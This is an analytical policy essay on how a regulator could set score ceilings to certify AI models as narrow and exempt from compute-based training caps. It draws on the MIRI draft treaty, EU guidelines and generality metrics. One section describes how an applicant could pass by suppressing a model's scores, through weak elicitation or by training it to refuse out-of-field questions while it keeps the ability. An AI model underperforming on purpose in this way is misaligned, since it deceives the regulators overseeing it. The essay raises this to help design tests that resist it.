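# Setting pass-fail thresholds for certifying an AI model as narrow

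## What a narrow-model certificate is and where the threshold comes in

Proposals to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI models usually rely on a training cap, which is a legal limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a model. They usually also allow for systems built for one kind of work, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins or software that drives a car. These aims conflict because some narrow systems also take a great deal of computation to train, so a rule based on computation alone would restrict them along with the general-purpose models it was meant for. A narrow-model certificate would resolve this conflict case by case, through an official finding that a given model lacks general capability and so is exempt from the cap.

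Nobody issues narrow-model certificates yet. To do so, an authority would have to test each model and compare its score with a ceiling, above which it would refuse the certificate. Suppose a laboratory applies for a certificate for a protein model. The authority gives the model 200 tasks from outside biology, such as law, programming and planning, and sets the ceiling at 30 solved tasks. A model that solves 12 gets its certificate, and one that solves 60 does not. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the ceiling and in determining whether 12 was the best the model could do.

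### Why training caps count operations

Drafters write training caps in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that make up training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote such a cap in full treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

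Under the draft, states ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP, and every run above 10^23 FLOP that continues the training of an existing model. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need advance approval and work under monitoring. Below 10^22 FLOP, they need no approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The ban is strict by the standards of its time, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that was already public, had taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

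Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the trained system, but nobody can predict those with confidence beforehand, so they use operations instead. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that a developer can estimate the computation before a run begins, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. Capability becomes apparent only once the model exists, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain.

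Training computation does not reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Observed regularities called scaling laws relate it to a model's average error in predicting text. Using them to forecast whether a model will be able to design a virus or run a research project requires linking that error to real abilities, which is hard, and assuming that algorithms and data stay the same, which they have not. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after two years what would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start.

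FLOP is a rough guide to how capable a general model will be. But a weather model and a chatbot can have the same FLOP count, so any exemption for narrow models needs a second measure to determine whether a model is general.

### An exemption with no test attached

The exemption clause in the MIRI draft, Article IV, paragraph 4, lets the Coalition Technical Body authorize carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe, subject to a veto by the states on the Executive Council. A carve-out can either permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, a later abridgement with the same limits, describes the clause as a power to authorize certain specialized training runs.

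The paragraph gives no test, measure or criterion for "deemed safe". Article VIII, which restricts research, is no more exact. It permits and encourages work on drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and similar applications, provided the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The draft gives inspectors no method for establishing this.

The carve-outs fit poorly with the rest of the design. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps because numbers prevent disputes over qualitative wording, and they point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The carve-outs bring back qualitative wording where applicants have most reason to dispute it. They are also defined by activity, although the danger comes from the model. "Medical technology" covers a program that outlines tumours on a scan,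 but it could also cover a large language model trained on the whole internet and then on some medical textbooks.

The paper describes its numbers as guesses and leaves many details to annexes that negotiators would write. The draft's technical body could do the testing, since Article XIII lets it test new models in secure conditions. But those tests are meant to update the FLOP limits, and nothing connects them to the carve-outs. The draft does put the burden of proof on the applicant. It counts unauthorized development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an applicant without a carve-out cannot argue afterwards that the model was harmless.

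### When the authority can look

An authority can draw a line before training, during it or after it, and it knows different things each time.

Before training, the MIRI draft requires the applicant to hand over all training code, all training data and an estimate of the FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the facility. An inspector can learn a lot about some narrow models from these materials. If a model will take in only satellite readings and output only pressure maps, the inspector can be fairly sure without any test that it will not write software. The inspector can be less sure if the training data include large amounts of text or code. A ceiling on test scores cannot be applied at this stage because there is no model to test.

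During training, the authority can examine checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model saved along the way. Under the draft, the technical body may demand these checkpoints and order a pause if it sees "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, but the draft does not define "worrisome". A checkpoint score above the ceiling is reason enough to stop the run, because a copy with the unwanted ability already exists. A model that scores below the ceiling at a checkpoint may still acquire the ability later in the run.

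The authority can certify a model only after training is finished. If it refuses, it can still block the model's release or make the developer lock it away or delete it, but it cannot undo the training, and the reason for counting FLOP was to control training before it happened. A run above 10^24 FLOP therefore needs permission before it starts as well as a certificate at the end. The technical body would let the run begin based on its ingredients, monitor the checkpoints, and learn only at the end whether that decision was right.

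A model can also change after it is certified. The MIRI draft exempts training runs below 10^22 FLOP from oversight, and it counts fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as a training run. A developer could therefore have a model certified and then teach it new skills for about a week on sixteen chips before having to tell anyone. This means a certificate covers only one version of a model, unless the authority adds conditions on later changes.

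### A test the applicant passes by scoring low

A narrow-model certificate goes to a model that does badly outside its field. Without the certificate the model may be illegal, so the applicant has a strong interest in low scores outside that field. Developers usually have the opposite incentive. When a company publishes results on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, it wants a high score and has every reason to word the questions well, give the model tools and allow it time.

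Low scores are also easy to produce. A high score shows that the model has the ability, unless the answers leaked into the training data, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that nobody tried hard to find it. Without falsifying any result, the applicant can use bare instructions, withhold tools, shorten the time allowed, or train the model to decline any question outside its declared field even though it still has the knowledge to answer. Testers use the term elicitation for the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and in this kind of test the applicant, who knows the model best, gains from doing it poorly. MIRI lists poor elicitation among the reasons it is hard to know how capable existing models are, even though the makers of those models compete for high scores.

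Commercial incentives partly check false claims that a model is narrow. A company that tells the regulator its model can only transcribe will have trouble selling it as an assistant, and customers soon notice what a product can do. This check doesn't work for models a company keeps in-house, which a cap on training is also supposed to cover.

### The European Commission's test of generality

The closest thing to such a test in existing law comes from the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Providers could not easily apply that definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a working rule that treats a model as general-purpose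 if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text, code or speech), images from text, or video from text.

The figure of 10^23 FLOP comes from a recital of the Act that mentions models with at least a billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. It is roughly the compute developers use to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. The consultation draft of April 2025 set the threshold at 10^22 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, 2025). The Commission raised it after concluding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not regard as representative of what the Act should cover. The condition about outputs rests on the Commission's view that a model that can generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model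 such a wide range of abilities.

Both conditions together give only an indication. The European Commission calls it "not an absolute rule", and exceptions run both ways. A model that meets the conditions but lacks significant generality is not general-purpose, and a model that misses them but displays significant generality is. The guidelines work through a series of cases:

| Model | Training FLOP | Meets the indication? | Commission's conclusion |
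|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad internet text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely general-purpose |
| Language model unable to do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | Not general-purpose |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | Not general-purpose if competent only at this |
| Image upscaling (raising resolution) | 10^24 | Yes | Not general-purpose if competent only at this |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | Not general-purpose; a narrow range of tasks confirms it |
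| Weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | Not general-purpose; a narrow range of tasks confirms it |

The Commission approved this text on 18 July 2025. Formal adoption was to follow once translations were ready, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, and the Commission now offers the guidelines in all 24 official languages. They interpret the Act as it stood before a regulation of 8 July 2026 amended it. That regulation became applicable on 27 July, according to Mayer Brown (2026), and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up its amendments. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

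### What the guidelines leave undefined

The worked cases are less useful to a certifier as precedents than they seem. In each of the narrow cases at 10^24 FLOP, the Commission reasons that if the model can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, it is not general-purpose. A certifying authority's whole task would be to find out whether a model meets that condition, and the guidelines do not say how many tasks make a wide range, how well a model must do a task to count as competent at it, or what tests would show either.

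They also don't define what counts as one task. Transcribing speech in a hundred languages might be one task or a hundred. The Commission treats modelling "weather patterns or physical systems" as a narrow set, yet physical systems include both bridges and chemical reactors. The Commission is also loose about outputs: the rule refers to making images from text, but the Commission counts an upscaler, which starts from an image, as meeting the indication.

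One case the Commission describes comes close to a performance standard. It concerns a sound-effects model that can also produce speech, but so poorly that the content does not stay consistent over a brief conversation. A tester could check for this, but the Commission sets no pass mark.

The Commission is deliberately vague. It considers a precise list of capabilities and tasks infeasible because models and their uses vary so much, and it wants conditions that small firms can check easily. A footnote adds that it may take benchmarks into account in future. This approach is defensible for the AI Act. Providers make the first judgement about their own models, and those with general-purpose models usually just have to document them, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk carry heavier duties. A developer wrongly caught by the rule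 does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas under a training cap the same judgement would decide whether the developer could train the model at all. The Commission's narrow examples are exactly at MIRI's prohibition line of 10^24 FLOP, which some scientific models already exceed. A slightly larger version of any of these examples would therefore need an exemption for narrow models, and nobody has written a test for that exemption.

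### The two errors and the two choices

An authority that sets a ceiling can mistakenly certify a model that is general or dangerous (false certification) or refuse a certificate to one that is narrow and safe (wrongful refusal). With a given test, it can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If it lowers the ceiling in the invented case from 30 tasks to 10, it will catch more of the general models disguised as narrow ones, but it will also turn away the protein model that solved 12.

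A certification scheme must also choose whether its ceiling is an absolute or a frontier-pegged threshold. An absolute threshold is set without reference to what other current models can do, such as 30 tasks out of 200. A frontier-pegged threshold is set relative to the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, such as a quarter of the best current model's score.

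The remaining choice is whether the rule is fixed or open to revision. The MIRI draft allows its FLOP limits to be revised. The technical body may propose changes, and the Director-General may change the limits immediately in an emergency. Pegging and revision are easy to confuse because both move the threshold. A pegged threshold moves automatically whenever a better model appears, while an absolute one moves only when someone with the authority changes it.

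## Choosing what to measure and how scores combine into one verdict

An authority needs a number to compare with a ceiling before it can fix the ceiling or peg it to the frontier. "Narrow" could mean that a model is weak outside its declared field, that it does few kinds of work competently, or that it is much better inside its field than outside. A weather model gets the same verdict under all three definitions, but the verdict can differ for a language model with a speciality, which is the hardest kind of applicant to judge.

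### Level, breadth and gap

The most direct measure is the model's ability outside its declared field. Testers give it tasks from other fields and record how well it does. This comes closest to the purpose of a training cap, which is to stop people building capable general models. But a raw percentage depends on how hard the tasks are. The same model can drop from 40% to 20% if the testers pick harder questions.

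Breadth is a count of the tasks a model does competently. The hypothetical 200-task test for the protein model measured breadth, but a count doesn't distinguish which tasks a model solved or how hard they were. Twelve solved tasks could be easy ones from law, planning and programming, or they could all be difficult programming tasks. A model that can do school homework in forty subjects also counts as broader than one that can only program, but does so at a professional level, though the second may worry the authority more.

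The gap is the score inside the field minus the score outside it. It is a poor test of narrowness, although it matches the everyday idea of a specialist. Suppose a chemistry model scores 80% in chemistry and 30% elsewhere, a gap of 50 points. If more training raises its chemistry score to 95%, the gap grows to 65 points and the model looks narrower, although it can still do everything it could before. A bad transcription prototype that scores 20% inside its field and 5% outside has a gap of only 15 points, so it looks general. The gap is more useful as a warning sign. If a language model reasons well through chemistry problems but fails at similar problems about tax, testers should ask whether someone has suppressed its other abilities.

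### Separating breadth from strength

An average score mixes up how broad a model is with how strong it is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents that each solve 62.5% of the same items. The more general agent solves the easy items and fails the hard ones. The other does about equally well at every difficulty, because it fails everything in one of four domains.

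Their solution is to give every task a difficulty, h, and plot the share of tasks the agent solves at each difficulty, ψ(h). Capability is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They then calculate a second quantity, which grows when the agent's successes lie at higher difficulties:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

From these they get the spread, S, and the generality, Γ:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)  and  Γ = 1/S

If an agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. An agent that solves hard tasks while failing easy ones has a large spread and a low generality. Three invented models, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10, show how the formulas behave:

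| Invented model | What it solves | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generalist | Every task up to difficulty 4 | 4 | 0 | Infinite |
| Specialist | Only tasks in its field (40% of the test), at every difficulty | 4 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| Generalist with a speciality | Every task up to difficulty 4, then only its field | 6.4 | 2.9 | 0.34 |

The weak generalist and the specialist have the same capability, but a certifier can use the spread to distinguish them without sorting the tasks into fields. An applicant would therefore gain nothing by redrawing the boundary of its field. But the generalist with a speciality is the weak generalist after extra training. It has gained abilities and lost none, yet its generality has fallen from infinite to 0.34. If certificates required low generality, a developer could get closer to one by teaching chemistry to a general assistant.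 The weak generalist would also fail under this rule, though it may be harmless.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that capability and generality can vary independently in practice. Among 496 people solving mazes, the correlation was 0.03. In a test of continuing letter series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the 48 humans. The programs solved some difficult series but failed simple ones that followed a different pattern.

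This method's results depend heavily on the measure of difficulty. For 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one difficulty measure and 0.11 with another. An authority would therefore have to decide how difficult each task is before it could assess a model's generality.

### Scores that do not depend on how hard the test is

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides difficulty levels of this kind for language tasks. Its 18 scales each run from 0, for no demand, to "5+". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. A puzzle about what a character in a story wrongly believes might be at level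 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with the agreed ratings of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues take at each level only the questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale, so that poor reasoning does not pass for missing knowledge. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. In its basic form, the chance of success at level l is

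P(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(l − a)))

where a is the ability and k sets how steeply the curve falls. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out at 4.3 on knowledge of natural science. It answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. If testers repeated the hardest questions 500 times over, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. An applicant who wants a low score therefore gains nothing by pressing for a harder mix of questions.

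A certifier can test only a sample of tasks, so it also matters whether the results carry over to untested ones. Zhou and colleagues used the demand levels to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, their predictions averaged 0.84. The average fell to 0.81 for kinds of task left out of the predictor's training and to 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. A certificate based on one set of tests would therefore be some evidence of how a model performs on other tasks, but it could not rule out surprises. The scales also cover only text, so they can't be used on a model that outputs pressure maps, and they include few questions on social or spatial understanding.

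*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the scales to test for the "significant generality" that the AI Act leaves undefined. Written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, it is the closest thing regulators have to a working generality test. Testers first define exactly what they are evaluating, then exclude any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, speech or worked examples. This exclusion alone should rule out most weather models. The remaining models take tests in four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. If a model works in several media, testers use the results from its best one.

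Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers, but they show what different choices would do to the same 15 models. They compare an ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the ability levels with geometric and harmonic means, which give more influence to low scores:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
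| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |

The threshold mattered much more than the type of mean. Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of about 4.0 fits the intuitive idea of a general-purpose model and give GPT-4o as an example, yet their table puts GPT-4o at 3.90. GPT-3.5 Turbo falls below every threshold they discuss, although it will attempt almost any question. A certifier that used any of these thresholds as a ceiling would therefore pass GPT-3.5 Turbo as narrow, even though it is a weak generalist. That may be acceptable if the aim is to limit dangerous ability, but it is harder to accept if the developer can later strengthen the model with more training.

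They call the arithmetic mean a reasonable choice because it is simple and the alternatives give nearly the same answer. The methods do agree on the models they tested, but those were all language models with fairly even abilities. Models submitted for narrow certification will often have very uneven abilities. The four domains also omit planning and acting, which was among the 14 that Burden and colleagues chose from. Tests for a training cap meant to prevent loss of control would need to cover it.

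### What a total can hide

The best-known single score for generality compares a model with a well-educated adult. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching such a person's range and skill. They adapt ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and the total is their sum:

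Score = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
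| Total | 27% | 57% |

An authority that set a 30% ceiling on this total would certify GPT-4 as narrow. Hardly anyone would call it that, since it wrote essays and code and answered questions on most subjects. It stays under the ceiling because the total counts hearing, vision and lasting memory as heavily as knowledge and writing. A separate 30% ceiling on each ability would disqualify it, because it scores above 30% in four of them.

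Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, since a model could score 90% with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) makes the same objection to equal weights, because a model could earn nine points for speed and still be unable to retain anything new. Both worry that a high total will make a model look more general than it is. A certifier has the opposite worry, because a few zeros can make a capable model look narrow.

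That difference matters when choosing a replacement for the sum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same ten abilities and points out that the original total is an arithmetic mean. Someone wary of calling a model general too soon might prefer a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. But GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, so its plain geometric mean is zero, and a certifier who used that mean would certify GPT-5 as narrow at any ceiling.

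The choice of tasks within each ability matters too. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as rhythm, and no item directly measures whether a model can work alone for hours. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses a shorter list of five domains from the same theory and grades each 0, 0.5 or 1. These grades are quick to assign, but a model that narrowly misses a grade can get the same mark as one that misses it by a wide margin.

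An established list of domains appeals to a certifier mainly because the applicant did not write it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-domain score with this advantage, since nobody can quietly narrow the list after seeing how a system performs. It also distinguishes breadth across domains from the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and says that whoever adapts the tests and sets the weights should disclose those choices.

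### Combining the scores of a chemistry assistant

Suppose a company takes a general language model, trains it further on chemistry and applies for a narrow-model certificate. The authority tests the model in three domains outside chemistry and sets a ceiling of 30%. The model scores 27% in reasoning, 45% in coding and 6% in long autonomous tasks, where it must work for hours without help. The scores are invented and the ceiling is arbitrary, though in practice the authority might base the ceiling on human performance or earlier models. The example ignores sampling error for now.

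The verdict depends entirely on the combination rule:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean at most 30% | 26% | Pass |
| Geometric mean at most 30% | 19.4% | Pass |
| Harmonic mean at most 30% | 13.3% | Pass |
| No more than one domain above 30% | One domain, coding | Pass |
| Weighted mean at most 30%, with coding worth half and the others a quarter each | 30.8% | Refuse |
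| Every domain at most 30% | Coding at 45% | Refuse |

The assistant passes under the mean because its failure at long tasks offsets its skill at coding. This is sometimes reasonable, since a model that cannot stay on course for an hour is less able to use its coding skill unsupervised. But a person can work around that weakness by giving it one small task after another, and then the 45% matters on its own. Burden and colleagues describe the geometric and harmonic means as more cautious about calling a model general-purpose. For a certifier worried about wrongly certifying a model as narrow, they are less cautious, because they pull an uneven model's score further below the ceiling.

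Adding domains in which a model is weak also lowers any mean. If the authority adds music and image recognition to the test and the assistant scores zero in both, its arithmetic mean falls from 26% to 15.6%, even though it can code exactly as well as before. Under a ceiling in every domain, extra domains can only add ways to fail, so a long list will fail some harmless models with one unrelated skill, such as a translation model that is good at crosswords.

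Weights let the authority count the abilities it fears most more heavily, but the choice of weights can then be disputed. If reasoning and autonomous tasks share the remaining weight equally, the assistant fails once coding counts for more than about 47% of the total. The authority could avoid that dispute by deriving the weights from data. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* does something similar, though its purpose is to identify the most capable general models. It uses principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of benchmark scores along which models differ most. Zhou and colleagues object to such methods because the results shift whenever a new set of models joins the comparison. Another problem for certification is that the combination that best separates general models from one another may not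 measure the abilities that make a model dangerous.

The authority can express its priorities better by setting a separate ceiling for each domain. It could allow scores of up to 50% in coding, 30% in reasoning and only 10% in long autonomous tasks. The assistant would pass, and a low score in one domain would not offset a high score in another. If the authority thinks coding is the greater danger, it can lower that ceiling without changing the others. It would still have to justify three numbers instead of one, but people could discuss each ability separately.

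The company could also declare its field to be "chemistry and scientific software", on the grounds that chemists write code to run simulations. Coding would then fall inside the field, the outside mean would drop to 16.5%, and no outside domain would exceed 30%. The authority can prevent this by fixing the list of general domains itself and testing all of them whatever the applicant declares. A company that needs coding could ask for a higher coding ceiling and explain why.

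It also helps to know what the model could do before it became a chemistry assistant. A companion study for the Joint Research Centre proposes comparing a model's capability profile before and after a modification to decide whether the result counts as a new model. If the original scored about the same in reasoning, coding and autonomous tasks, the chemistry training added a speciality without narrowing the model. The European Commission generally treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, but the amount of computation does not show which abilities the training added or removed.

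### Why narrow models can need a hazard ceiling

All the rules so far use generality ceilings, which limit ability outside the declared field. A model can pass every one of them and still be dangerous. For example, a biological design model might score 2% in reasoning, coding and every other general domain but be able to propose changes that help a virus escape the immune system. This dangerous ability lies inside the declared field, so tests outside the field won't detect it. Hendrycks and colleagues make a related distinction when they list "Pandemic AI", an AI that can engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, separately from AGI. They note that some of the dangerous kinds of AI on their list could arrive before AGI.

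People who study biological risk describe existing tools in similar terms. Writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, Smith, Rose and colleagues call AI-enabled biological tools "narrow but highly capable" and warn that they could assist several steps in developing a biological weapon (*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*). In 2025 CLTR and the research organisation RAND produced a Global Risk Index that identified more than 1,000 of these tools, including several dozen state-of-the-art ones relevant to steps towards a weapon. Zakaria (2026), presenting the work for RAND Europe in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, stressed that the models which speed up drug and vaccine research could also help someone design new pathogens or get around existing countermeasures. RAND's follow-up to the index, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO)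 for AI Biological Tools*, gives protein design and the prediction of viral mutations as examples of abilities that could be misused.

A certifier could use such an index to decide which applicants need a hazard test, but a rating of existing tools cannot establish whether a new model is safe. For that, the certifier needs a hazard ceiling, which limits a specific dangerous ability, whatever domain it falls in. For the design model, specialists would choose an ability that matters for making a weapon, measure how much the model adds to what people can do with ordinary tools, and refuse the certificate if the increase exceeds a set level.

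The hazard score has to stay out of any average. If the authority averaged it with the general domains, the design model's 2% scores would offset its dangerous one. The sensible rule is that a model must pass both kinds of ceiling:

certify only if every general score ≤ its generality ceiling, and every hazard score ≤ its hazard ceiling

Hazard ceilings are more likely than generality ceilings to rule out abilities a model needs for its intended work. A chemistry assistant can often lose its coding ability and remain useful to chemists. A vaccine-design model may need to predict which mutations let a virus escape immunity, but an attacker would want the same ability, so the model may fail the hazard ceiling. The authority could instead allow the model with restrictions on who may use it, but it should present that decision as a conditional licence, not as a finding that the model is harmless.

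President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 treated narrow biological models as a separate risk. It told the government to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, but set the limit a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The order therefore applied closer scrutiny to models specialised in biological sequences than to general ones, whereas the MIRI draft can exempt a model for being narrow. The order used computation and the type of training data as proxies for danger, and set no hazard ceiling on what a model could do. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

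## Absolute thresholds and how to anchor them

The 30% ceiling for the chemistry assistant was arbitrary, and a company denied a certificate for scoring 31% could fairly ask why the line was not at 35%. An authority that sets an absolute threshold needs an anchor, a fact independent of the applicant that determines where the line falls. It could use the score expected from random guessing, an older model's score, human performance, or an estimate of how much harm is tolerable.

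### Chance and simple baselines

The lowest anchor is the score a model could get with no relevant ability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25% on average. An authority could refuse to certify any model that, outside its field, clearly beats guessing or beats a trivial program, such as one that always picks the longest answer. This rule needs very little evidence, and nobody has to judge what counts as general.

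The guessing rate matters even if the authority puts its ceiling higher. If s is the score and c is the score from guessing, the share of the remaining marks that the model has earned is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 30% on a four-option test becomes 6.7% under this formula. On a test where the model has to write out its answers, guessing earns almost nothing, so the score stays at 30%. A 30% ceiling is therefore more than four times as strict on the first test as on the second, and a rule that gives a percentage without naming the test format does not define a threshold.

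Almost every narrow model that works with language would fail if the ceiling were set at chance level. A translation model has to know what words refer to, so it will answer some geography and law questions correctly even if it can't do legal work. A chance-level ceiling suits models that should not understand the questions at all, such as a protein model with a small text interface. For any other model, the authority has to decide how far above chance is acceptable on some basis other than the guessing rate.

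### A preserved reference model

A reference model is a named, preserved model whose measured ability sets the threshold. PauseAI (2024), which campaigns for a global halt to training the most capable models, used GPT-4 as the reference model in an October 2024 proposal. The proposal would have allowed training of general systems "more powerful than GPT-4" only if someone could guarantee their safety.

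To apply such a rule, the authority runs the reference model and the applicant's model on the same tasks and compares their scores. If the reference model scores 40% on the first version of a test and 22% on a harder replacement, the ceiling drops to 22% but still represents the same level of ability. None of the other anchors carries over to a new test so easily. The ceiling remains absolute because the preserved reference model does not improve as frontier models do.

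The authority must be able to run the exact model it uses as a reference. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4 and controls access to all of them, so an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, would be a safer choice. Testers must also decide how much effort to put into getting the best performance from the old model. Since 2023, they have learned better ways of prompting models and giving them tools. If they use these methods only on the applicant's model, the comparison will overstate its strength. Using them on both models is fairer, but it raises the reference score and therefore the ceiling, which can keep rising as testers become more skilled.

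"More powerful" is also ambiguous when a model's abilities are uneven. A chemistry assistant might beat GPT-4 at coding and lose to it everywhere else, so the authority would have to compare the two domain by domain. Nor is a reference model safe just because it is old. The best argument for choosing GPT-4 is that millions of people have used it without a catastrophe. That is some evidence about general assistants of similar strength, but little evidence about a virus-design model that scores below GPT-4 on every general test.

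### Human performance

People find human comparisons easier to understand than benchmark percentages, and legislators have started to use them. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers catastrophic incidents in which a model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A certifier could anchor general ability in a similar way, for example by refusing any model that performs as well as a novice, a graduate or a working professional outside the model's declared field.

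The choice among these makes a large difference. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, covering 57 subjects that include law, medicine and physics. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, who published it in 2020, found that crowd workers without special training answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and they estimated that experts would get about 90%. A novice ceiling would therefore be about 55 points lower than a professional one. The expert figure also assumes a different expert for each subject, so a model could have far broader knowledge than any human and still pass under a ceiling of 90%.

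Human baselines are expensive to measure properly. The authority has to recruit enough people at each level and give them the same time and tools as the model. That is feasible for exam questions but hard for a task that takes a professional two weeks. Human skills also tend to occur together in ways that a model's do not. Someone who passes a law exam can usually also follow a client's story over several meetings, while a model may pass the exam and lose track of the story within an hour. Exam results can therefore suggest that such a model can do a professional's job when it can't.

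### Pass marks set by panels of judges

Exam boards have long had to turn phrases such as "minimally competent" into numbers. One common procedure is named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, who only just deserves to pass, and each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The board averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark.

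Here is an invented example in which three judges think about a borderline graduate facing five general tasks:

| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a contract | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Plan a delivery route | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Find a fault in a short program | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Check a tax return | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
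| Design a small experiment | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Total | 2.70 | 2.20 | 2.90 | 2.60 |

The panel expects the borderline graduate to solve 2.6 of the five tasks, so the pass mark is 52%. Judge B alone would have set it at 44% and Judge C at 58%. Boards usually let judges discuss such differences and revise their estimates, which brings the estimates closer together but does not make them correct.

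The bookmark method, which test publishers developed in the 1990s, requires fewer estimates from judges. Staff use real candidates' results to arrange the questions from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads through them and places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly would fall below a set level, usually two in three. The pass mark is the ability level at which a candidate has that chance of answering the bookmarked question correctly.

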